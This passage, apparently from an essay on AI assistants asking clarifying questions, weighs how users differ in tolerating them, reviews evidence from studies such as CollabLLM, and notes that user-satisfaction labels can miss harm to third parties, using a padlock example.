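They can still disagree about how annoying it is to be asked. Suppose c is 0.1 for half of users and 0.5 for the rest, and that a wrong guess leaves a user without a useful answer. A model that guesses right 60% of the time is then worth 0.6 to everyone, while a model that asks is worth 0.9 to the first half and 0.5 to the second. Both halves could watch the same conversations, agree on every outcome and still want different models. Asking has the higher average value, at 0.7, but half of users would prefer the model that guesses.

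This remaining disagreement resembles the one over length, and a developer could let users choose how often the model asks clarifying questions. This carries little risk on ordinary requests, and users who choose fewer questions can still correct the model's assumptions if it states them.

There is little evidence about whether real users like being asked clarifying questions. Herlihy and colleagues cite studies of search engines and older conversational systems in which users engaged with such questions, but people who answer a question may still have preferred not to be asked. In the CollabLLM study, each person used only one assistant, so the results show an average benefit but not how many people would have preferred fewer questions. A better test would have the same people bring their own requests to models that ask, guess or list answers, and let them leave whenever they like.

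As with personalised rewards, the user's satisfaction isn't enough when a request could harm others. In the padlock example, the model could ask, "Is this your storage unit?" A tenant and a thief would both say yes, and both would be pleased if the model then explained how to pick the lock. Both would therefore score the question highly in a double-turn label, although it did nothing to protect the unit's owner.
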